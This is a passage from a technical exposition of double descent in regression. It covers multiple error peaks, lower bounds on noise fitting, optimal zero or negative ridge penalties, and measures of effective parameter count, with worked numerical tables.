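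Beyond p = n there are more equations than weights, and h is their least-squares solution. Adding an equation can make h longer or shorter. Chen and colleagues prove that, if all true coefficients are zero, features can be chosen to produce any sequence of rises and falls in test error from p = n + 8 onwards. The first n + 8 features are standard normal, which keeps the averages in the proof finite.

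Adding a normal feature with a very small variance v can make the error fall. On average, its equation adds v(‖h‖² + 1) to the sum of squares that h minimizes. The v‖h‖² term is a ridge penalty, which makes h shorter. The rule for adding one direction gives the same result, since any weak enough direction lowers the fitted noise.

Adding a feature whose values cluster tightly around −μ, 0 and μ with equal probability makes the error rise if μ is very large. If all n training values fall in the middle cluster, the fit bases the feature's coefficient on tiny values, then multiplies it by about ±μ for two in three new points. The resulting errors can raise the average over all training sets by any amount if μ is large enough. But with 100 data points, the probability of such a training set is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, so no simulation would show this part of the rise. In a typical training set, the feature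 acts like one very strong direction, which for isotropic features raises the fitted noise slightly once p is above 2n.

Chen and colleagues extend the result to random non-zero coefficients that are small compared with the noise. For isotropic features, their condition for test error to fall allows an SNR of up to about γ/(γ − 1)², which is 2 at p = 2n and 0.12 at p = 10n. Beyond p = 2n, the condition holds only for signals so weak that the interpolator does worse than predicting zero. They add that such complicated curves rarely appear in practice.

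### A second peak from ordinary features

Normally distributed features can also produce a second peak, without relying on rare training sets. One example has 100 data points, noise variance 0.1 and true coefficients of zero, so the excess error comes only from fitting noise. The first 100,000 features are weak directions whose variances sum to 1. As they are added, the error peaks at p = 100 and then falls to 0.0001. The next features are strong directions of variance 1. The table gives the values of the κ formula.

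| Strong directions | Share w of a new strong direction | 2q | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.093 |
| 90 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.385 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.452 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.011 |

The second peak comes at 101 strong directions, where the model has 100,101 parameters for 100 data points.

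A new direction raises the fitted noise when its share w is above 2q, where q is a weighted average of the existing directions' shares. At first the weak directions dominate this average and q is close to zero, so each new strong direction raises the error. As strong directions are added, q rises, while w falls because κ grows. w falls to 2q at 101 strong directions. In general, this happens when the number of strong directions equals n plus the ratio of the total weak variance to the variance of one strong direction.

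The second peak is near n because the weak directions act as a ridge penalty, equal to 1 here, on the strong coefficients. The strong part of the fit is then a ridge regression with its own threshold, where the number of strong features equals the number of data points. The penalty only smooths the peak. If the weak variances sum to 0.01 instead of 1, the peak's height is about 5, and if they sum to 10, it is 0.12.

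Further levels of variance add further peaks. After 1,000 strong directions, adding 100 directions of variance 10,000 raises the error again, from 0.011 to 1.5.

The number of peaks here also depends on the order of the features. If the 200 strong directions enter first, the error has one peak instead of two, at p = 100, and then falls to 0.10. Adding the 100,000 weak directions lowers it to 0.096, the same value as in the table, because the final model is the same in either order.

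These peaks don't require noise in the responses. If the variance of 0.1 comes from signal in the weak directions instead, the fit misses nearly all of that signal, and the test error barely changes in any row. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) derives this for covariances whose eigenvalues form widely separated levels, where each level behaves like an isotropic regression with extra noise and an extra ridge penalty from the weaker levels. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (2022) computes exact curves with several peaks for noiseless data and follows them during training. In its example with two peaks, the second develops fully only after very long training.

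### Levels that nonlinear features create

Separate levels also arise without anyone designing them. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) studies regression on random nonlinear features of isotropic data. If the data have D dimensions and there are p > D features, the feature covariance has D large eigenvalues from the linear part of the features and many small ones from the nonlinear part. Test error as a function of n has one peak at n = D and another at n = p. The first peak is less sharp because the nonlinear part acts as a penalty.

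Kernel regression has a whole series of levels. Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai (2019), in *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants*, consider inputs with d independent coordinates and a kernel that is a smooth function of the inner product of two inputs. There are about d^k polynomial terms of degree k, and each has variance of order d^(−k). If n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), the excess error is at most a constant times

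d^k/n + n/d^(k+1).

This bound has the same form as the error from noise with a few strong and many weak directions. The terms up to degree k are the strong directions, and those of degree k + 1 are the weak ones that absorb the noise. The bound is large when n is close to a power of d and smallest at n = d^(k+1/2), halfway between two powers on a log scale.

With n = 5,000 data points and constants ignored, the bound is about 1 at d = 71, where d² is close to n. It is lower on either side, at 0.36 for d = 30 and 0.12 for d = 292. The number of features is infinite in every case, so none of these peaks comes from p reaching n.

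As Chen and colleagues point out, an upper bound with several peaks does not prove that the error has several peaks. Liang and colleagues left a matching lower bound open, but when they simulated the variance with 5,000 data points, it had several peaks at the predicted places.

### Peaks below p = n

*Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (Li and Sonthalia, 2023) gives two examples in which the peak comes before p = n.

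In one, a share π of the data points is isotropic and the others all lie on a single line through the origin. The points on the line determine only one combination of the coefficients, so the fit has to estimate everything else from the other πn points. The error therefore peaks at p = πn. Before the peak, the excess error is

σ²π · p/(πn − p),

which is the isotropic formula with πn data points, multiplied by π because new points on the line cost almost nothing. With 100 data points, half of them on the line, the error peaks at p = 50 and falls from there on.

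This drop in test error before p = n does not contradict the theorem of Chen and colleagues. The 100 data points span only 51 dimensions, so the columns of X are linearly dependent when p exceeds 51. The model does not fit the training data exactly at any p, because a single coefficient cannot match the noisy responses of 50 points on the same line.

*The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* generalizes this to data in which some points have zero variance in some directions. The simplest case splits into two regressions. Suppose 60 data points vary only in a first group of features, 40 vary only in a second group, and the model adds features from both groups at the same rate. The second group reaches its threshold of 40 features at p = 80, and the first reaches its threshold of 60 at p = 120. Test error peaks at these two thresholds but not at p = 100, where p equals n.

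The same paper finds extra peaks in practice after data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each data point to the training set, and two peaks in gene-expression data mixed with synthetic samples. If instead every point varies in every direction and the covariances share their eigenvectors, the variance becomes infinite only at p = n. The second peak in the earlier table is finite, so it is consistent with this.

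The other example of Li and Sonthalia uses ridge regression. The response depends on one strong direction, and the features also contain noise of total variance one. The fit minimizes the sum of squared errors plus m times the squared length of the coefficient vector. When p is fixed and n varies, the test error peaks at p/n = 1/(1 + m), which is n = 2p for m = 1. When n is fixed at 1,000 and p varies, the error peaks for m = 0.01 but not for 0.04 or 0.25. With larger penalties, the length of the coefficient vector still peaks although the error does not.

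### More data at a fixed number of features

As the isotropic model showed, more data can raise the test error when p is fixed. Nakkiran also derives what a single extra data point does in that model while n is below p. It increases the captured signal by r²/p on average. It also raises the fitted noise by about

(σ² + current fitted noise)/(p − n).

With 1,000 features, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.01, the fitted noise at 900 data points is 0.09. One more data point raises it by (0.09 + 0.01)/100 = 0.001, which equals the gain in signal. At 950 data points, the rise is 0.004 and the gain is still 0.001.

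When features have two levels of variance, adding data can raise test error over two separate ranges of n. With 100 strong directions and the 100,000 weak directions from the earlier example, the fitted noise is 0.093 at 50 data points, 0.452 at 100 and 0.096 at 200. The fitted noise rises again as n approaches the total number of features.

### The peak that noise forces

The second peak depends on the order and variance of the features, but the first is much harder to avoid. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves that noise always adds at least

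σ²n/(p + 1 − n) for p ≥ n,  and  σ²p/(n + 1 − p) for p ≤ n.

At p = n the bound is nσ². The bound holds for any n and p, even when features depend on each other. It requires independent data points, finite variances, an invertible covariance (for features with mean zero) and a training matrix that has full rank with probability one.

The proof for p ≥ n adapts the earlier calculation for normal features, in which each training point contributes σ² divided by its squared distance from the span of the others. Rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated with variance one cannot increase the fitted noise. After rescaling, the average squared distance is p − n + 1 for any distribution. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so each point contributes at least σ²/(p − n + 1) on average.

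Away from the peak, the bound is close to the value for normal features. With 30 features and 15 data points, it is 0.94σ², compared with 1.07σ² for normal features and 1.0σ² for features spread evenly over a sphere. Holzmüller also trained neural networks to produce features that pick up as little noise as possible, and the results support his conjecture that features spread evenly over a sphere are the best case.

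He proves that the rank condition holds for polynomial kernels on inputs with a density, for random wave features, and for random neural networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. The condition can fail for networks with ReLU activation, which is linear on each side of zero.

Without the rank condition, the peak can disappear. Suppose the features only record which of p equally likely bins an input falls in. The fit predicts the average training response in each bin, and zero in empty bins. With 30 bins and 30 data points, noise adds about 0.49σ² to the error, while the lower bound would be 30σ². Two points in the same bin have identical features, so the model cannot fit both of their noisy responses. The bound fails for the data with points on a line for the same reason.

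The bound also applies to the curves of Chen and colleagues, whose features satisfy its conditions. The researchers can choose whether the error rises or falls at each step from p = n + 8 onwards, but they cannot bring the excess error below the bound. With 100 data points, the excess error is at least 11σ² at p = 108, 0.99σ² at p = 200 and 0.11σ² at p = 1,000.

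## Tuned ridge regression and the effective number of parameters

Holzmüller's lower bound applies to least squares without a penalty. Ridge regression avoids it by minimizing

‖y − Xb‖² + τ‖b‖²,

which gives up the exact fit. With a well-chosen τ the peak at p = n disappears. In some problems, though, the best τ is zero or even negative.

### How a penalty removes the peak

The formula for the test error keeps its form, and only the equation for κ gains a term:

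Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + τ/κ = n.

The shares of the coefficients that the fit recovers now add up to n − τ/κ instead of n. Since τ/κ cannot exceed n, κ is at least τ/n. κ is therefore positive at p = n, which keeps df2 below n and the denominator 1 − df2/n away from zero. With 100 data points, 100 isotropic features and τ = 1, κ is 0.105 and the fitted noise is 4.5σ², whereas its expected value without the penalty is infinite.

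If df1 denotes the sum of the shares, the equation becomes τ = κ(n − df1). The right side increases with κ, and the test error depends on τ only through κ, so tuning the penalty amounts to choosing κ.

### The best penalty for isotropic data

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, study ridge regression on independent normal features of variance one, with all p features in the model. Let s_i be the singular values of X, with s_i = 0 for i above n. The corresponding directions are random, so each contains r²/p of the signal on average. In direction i, ridge regression has an average excess error of

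(τ²r²/p + σ²s_i²)/(s_i² + τ)².

The penalty τ = pσ²/r² minimizes this expression for every value of s_i, so the same penalty is best at every n. Each direction then contributes σ²/(s_i² + τ) to the error.

The table applies the κ formula to r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the values used for this model earlier.

| p/n | Excess error, minimum norm | Best τ/n | Excess error, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
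| 0.9 | 9 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.2 | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 0.22 | 1.98 |
| 1.81 | 3.47 | 0.36 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 3.83 | 0.6 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 2 | 4.59 |

With the best penalty, the test error has no peak and no second descent. It rises each time p increases because the problem gets harder. Far beyond the point where the unpenalized error peaks, the penalty makes little difference.

More data, on the other hand, never raises the expected test error of tuned ridge regression. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any true coefficients and any finite n and p, and the result also holds for any fixed penalty larger than the best one. In their proof, a new data point adds a row to X, which cannot lower any singular value, so no term σ²/(s_i² + τ) can rise. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, the minimum-norm error rises from 3.47 at 553 data points to 9.6 at 900, while the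 error with τ = 200 falls from 2.94 to 2.0.

### Adding features from a fixed pool

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that making the model larger never increases the test error of tuned ridge regression if the problem stays fixed. They project D isotropic features onto p random perpendicular directions. On average, this gives the same error as adding the features in random order, because the left-out signal again acts as noise.

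By the rule above, the best penalty is

τ = D/SNR + D − p,

which falls by one with each added feature. (Their lemma prints it with an extra factor of D/p.) With this penalty the expected test error is r²/D times the average of

τ + Σ_{i≤p} τ/(s_i² + τ).

An added feature lowers the first τ by one. It cannot lower any singular value, so the existing terms of the sum cannot rise. It also adds a new term of at most one, so the total cannot rise.

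The table uses the earlier example with 40 data points, a pool of 100 features, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The minimum-norm errors are exact averages for normally distributed features, and the errors with the best τ come from the κ formula.

| p | Test error, minimum norm | Best τ | Test error, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | – | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 84 | 0.98 |
| 40 | infinite | 64 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 44 | 0.85 |
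| 80 | 0.89 | 24 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.66 |

The two methods end at almost the same error. Most of the drop in the minimum-norm fit's error from its peak removes error that a penalty would have prevented. The extra features themselves lower the error from 1.04 to 0.66.

### Where tuning does not make the curve monotone

The result for model size depends on adding features in random order. If the most useful features enter first, a model with 14 features and no penalty has a test error of 0.12 in this example, and adding the other 86 raises it to 0.66 even with the best penalty. Adding features also eventually raises the tuned error in the model of Hastie and colleagues where the share of left-out signal is (1 + γ)^(−a). They find that tuned ridge regression does best near p = n, where the minimum-norm fit is worst. For a = 1.5, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the κ formula gives a lowest tuned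 test error of 4.67, near p = 1.1n, compared with 5.33 for the best minimum-norm fit. The tuned error rises to 5.61 at p = 10n.

More data can also hurt tuned ridge regression if the noise varies between data points. Nakkiran and colleagues construct an example with two features. With probability 0.98, a data point has features (1, 0) and response 1. Otherwise it has features (0, 1) and a response of +20 or −20, chosen at random. The best coefficients are (1, 0), with a test error of 8. With one data point, the best penalty is 0.17 and the expected test error is 8.157. With two, the best penalty is 0.64 and the expected test error is 8.179, so the excess over 8 rises by about 14%. The second point nearly doubles the chance that the sample contains a ±20 response. A penalty strong enough to limit the effect of that response also shrinks the first feature's coefficient, which could otherwise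 be fitted exactly because its responses have no noise.

For normal features with unequal variances and constant noise, Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that more data never hurts tuned ridge regression. They tested this with 30 features, 15 of variance 10 and 15 of variance 1. The test error without a penalty peaked near 15 data points and again at 30, but it fell throughout when they used the best penalty for each sample size.

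The proof that the curve is monotone works only if the penalty depends on the covariance. Transforming the features to be uncorrelated with variance one makes the problem isotropic, and the ridge penalty becomes a penalty on bᵀΣb, the variance of the predictions. But this penalty loses the advantage of strong directions. In the example with 100 data points, 10 strong directions and 1,000 weak ones, a fit that treats all 1,010 directions alike misses at least 90% of the signal, whereas the minimum-norm interpolator misses about 0.01% of a signal in the strong directions. Test error can therefore be much higher on a monotone curve than on one with a peak.

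Experiments with nonlinear models show a similar pattern. With random features of clothing images, the best penalty removed the peak in test error, whether data or features were added. A five-layer convolutional network trained on small colour photographs had a largely monotone error curve when the penalty was tuned at each width, but no single penalty was best for all widths.

In practice one has to estimate the best penalty. Hastie and colleagues prove that choosing it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each data point from a fit to all the others, does as well as using the true optimum in the limit of large n.

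### Zero and negative penalties

A positive penalty does not always help when p is far above n. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018), in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*, used the activity of 3,116 genes in the livers of 64 rats to predict 10 clinical measurements. With 50 randomly chosen genes, a positive penalty clearly gave the lowest cross-validation error. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried had the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others, the best penalty was larger, but a penalty close to zero was nearly as good. They saw the same effect in other genetic data sets.

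They reproduced it in a simulation with 64 data points, where each feature had variance 1.1 and covariance 0.1 with every other feature. This gives one strong direction with variance 1 + p/10 and p − 1 weak directions with variance 1. All coefficients are equal, so the whole signal lies in the strong direction, and the signal's variance is ten times that of the noise. The best penalty was negative from about 600 features on, and it was −150 at p = 1,000.

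The ridge penalty τ can be negative because the ridge solution can also be written as Xᵀ(XXᵀ + τI)⁻¹y, which is well defined as long as −τ is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. A negative penalty makes the fit overshoot the training responses instead of falling short of them.

It can help because the weak directions already act as a penalty. Kobak and colleagues prove that after adding q random features of variance τ/q, the minimum-norm fit's predictions converge to those of ridge regression with penalty τ as q grows. So every ridge regression with a positive penalty is the limit of exact fits with more and more useless features.

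Suppose there are k strong directions of equal variance that contain the whole signal, and so many weak ones that they act purely as a penalty T, their total variance. By the isotropic rule, the best total penalty on the strong coefficients is kσ²/‖β‖². The explicit penalty only has to make up the difference,

τ = kσ²/‖β‖² − T,

which is zero if the implicit ridge is exactly right and negative if it is too strong. The example with 10 strong directions of variance 1, a signal of variance 1, σ² = 0.1 and weak variances summing to 1 happens to give 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0. As the number of weak directions grows, no explicit penalty improves on the minimum-norm fit.

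When the number of weak directions is limited, an explicit penalty also reduces the noise that the fit picks up in them. This is why the best penalty in Kobak and colleagues' simulation stays positive until p is about 600, and why it then cancels only part of the implicit penalty. At p = 1,000 the weak directions act as a penalty of about 1,000, and cancelling all of it would make the fit pick up too much noise. The best explicit penalty is about −150 in both the simulation and the κ formula. It lowers the test error only slightly, from 1.257 at τ = 0 to 1.243, where the noise variance is 1.

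The gain is larger when the weak directions have far too much variance in total. In the earlier example with 100 data points and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.01, the excess error was 0.273 because the implicit ridge was too strong. By the κ formula, a penalty of −74 lowers the excess error to 0.077.

In the latent-space model, Hastie and colleagues find that for large p the error is lowest as the penalty shrinks to zero. As p grows, the minimum-norm fit approaches ridge regression on the d hidden variables with penalty d. The best penalty for that regression is d/SNR, where SNR is the ratio of ‖θ‖² to the response noise. The implicit penalty is therefore too strong whenever this SNR is above one, and a negative penalty lowers the error. In the example with 200 data points, 20 hidden variables and no response noise, the formula gives a negative best penalty once p is somewhat above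 900. At p = 2,000, a penalty of about −580 lowers the test error from 0.0213 to 0.0183.

All of this requires the signal to line up with the high-variance directions. If the true coefficients are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance r²/p, ridge regression with τ = pσ²/r² gives the average of β given the data, and no method has a lower expected error. This penalty is positive whenever there is noise, whatever the covariance. Kobak and colleagues argue that real data are often aligned, since regression on only the high-variance directions tends to work well. Simon and colleagues found a similar condition for power-law data, where fitting noisy data exactly can be optimal only if the coefficients are larger in the high-variance directions.

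### Counting parameters by their effect on predictions

A fit with a penalty and a fit without one can have the same p and very different errors, so p alone is a poor measure of how flexible a model is. Curth and colleagues argue that double descent is a product of this poor measure. Their replacement uses the weights h that turn the training responses into a prediction, hᵀy, and through which noise adds σ²‖h‖² to the error. They define the effective number of parameters as

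n × the average of ‖h‖² over a chosen set of inputs.

On the training inputs, the effective number of parameters equals p when p ≤ n, as in the classical definition from the statistics of smoothing, and stays at n for every model that fits the training data exactly. On new inputs, it can keep changing as p grows past n.

For isotropic normal features, the average of ‖h‖² on new inputs is the expected fitted noise divided by σ², so the effective number is

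n²/(p − n − 1) for p > n + 1,  and  np/(n − p − 1) for p < n − 1.

With 100 data points, it is 102 at p = 50, 101 at p = 200 and 11 at p = 1,000. By this count, the model with 1,000 features is about as simple as one with 10.

Curth and colleagues also trace the two descents to two different ways of adding parameters. They fitted linear regressions on random wave features of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, using only the k directions in which the training features vary most. The error followed a U as k grew with the number of excess features (those beyond k) fixed, but it only fell as they added excess features with k fixed. The minimum-norm fit has no excess features until k reaches n and then adds them at constant k, so its error curve follows the U first and the second descent after that. Switching from increasing k to adding excess features earlier moved or removed the peak, and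 alternating between the two produced several peaks. When they plotted the error against the effective number of parameters on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped. They found the same for decision trees and boosting, which adds up many small trees.

### Does the curve really fold back?

For linear regression, the new horizontal axis is the variance in other units. If the model includes every relevant feature,

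test error = σ² + bias + (σ²/n) × effective number.

The rising side of the U therefore follows from how the measure is defined. If the true coefficients are all zero, there is no bias, and every curve becomes the same straight line on this axis, including the curves of Chen and colleagues, whose rises and falls can be chosen freely.

The measure also does not determine the error, because models with the same effective number can have different bias. The table uses the isotropic model with all features included, 100 data points, r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

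| p | Effective number | Bias | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 102 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 0.45 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 101 | 2.5 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 4.5 | 4.61 |

In a plot of test error against the effective number of parameters, the models with p above n form a U with its bottom near 123, and the models with p below n form a separate line far below it. In the fixed pool with 40 data points and 100 features in random order, the models with p above n have the lower error instead. The models with 20 and 79 features both have an effective number of 42, but their test errors are 1.72 and 0.90 respectively. Whether the larger model predicts better depends on how much signal each model misses, which the effective number does not measure.

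Curth and colleagues still have good reasons for their choice. Statisticians had long measured complexity by variance on the training inputs, and the new definition only extends this to new inputs. Two other classical definitions measure how strongly a training response affects its own prediction, which has no meaning at a new point. For linear regression, the weights h depend only on the features, so one can compute the measure without the responses. The measure also shows that the flexibility classical theory warns about does not grow during the second descent, which counters the claim that double descent overturns the bias-variance trade-off.

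Statisticians also rarely saw a second descent partly because classical theory often deals with predicting new responses at the training inputs. A model that fits the training data exactly predicts the old response at each input, so its expected squared error is 2σ² for every p, and a second descent is impossible.

### Curvature and information

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, count parameters through the curvature of the training loss. For linear regression their effective dimensionality is

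Σ μ_j/(μ_j + α),

where μ_j are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, up to a constant factor, and α is a fixed positive number. It counts the directions in which the data pin down the coefficients. In image-recognition networks of increasing width it followed the test loss down the second descent, although they computed it from the training data alone. They also report that it tracks the second descent in a linear model with 200 data points, 20 informative features and a growing number of irrelevant ones.

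Curth and colleagues object that this measure does not fall past p = n in linear regression, and they are right. The non-zero eigenvalues of XᵀX are also those of XXᵀ. A new feature adds zzᵀ to XXᵀ, where z holds the feature's training values, and this cannot lower any eigenvalue. So with α fixed, adding a feature never lowers the measure. For 100 data points, isotropic features and α = 1, it is about 90 at p = 100, 99 at p = 200 and 99.9 at p = 1,000, while the fitted noise falls from infinity to 0.11σ². If the measure falls for a linear model, something else must be changing with p, such as α.

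*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses the same measure and calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity. It attributes the second descent partly to larger models having more flat directions, in which the coefficients can move without changing the training loss, and says this makes simple solutions easier to find. Linear regression has p − n flat directions, so it does gain them as p grows, but the data still determine only n directions. The paper's other reason, that the minimum-norm fit favors strong directions, agrees with the κ formula.

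An account based on information leads back to the same weights as Curth and colleagues' measure. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* defines expressed information as the information about the training sample that reaches a prediction at a new input. For minimum-norm regression with normal noise, if one reads the prediction with an added error of variance v, it is

½ ln(1 + σ²‖h‖²/v).

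This rises and falls with ‖h‖², so it peaks where the effective number of parameters does. In an experiment with 512 data points, random nonlinear features and 20% wrong labels, the expressed information was 0.26 bits at p = 64, 0.98 near the threshold and 0.57 at p = 4,096. The excess error rate followed the same pattern, at 3.4%, 33% and 9.9%. It fell steeply after the peak, but the model with 64 features still had by far the lowest excess error of the three.

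Both accounts suggest choosing the exact fit with the smallest value of their measure, which requires no held-out responses. In the information study, this worked well for classifiers that fit their training labels exactly, but the study finds that a similar rule for regression works only if the candidates have similar bias. The isotropic model in the table shows why. The rule would always pick the largest p, where the excess error approaches 5, although the best exact fit, at p = 1.81n, has an excess error of about 3.5.
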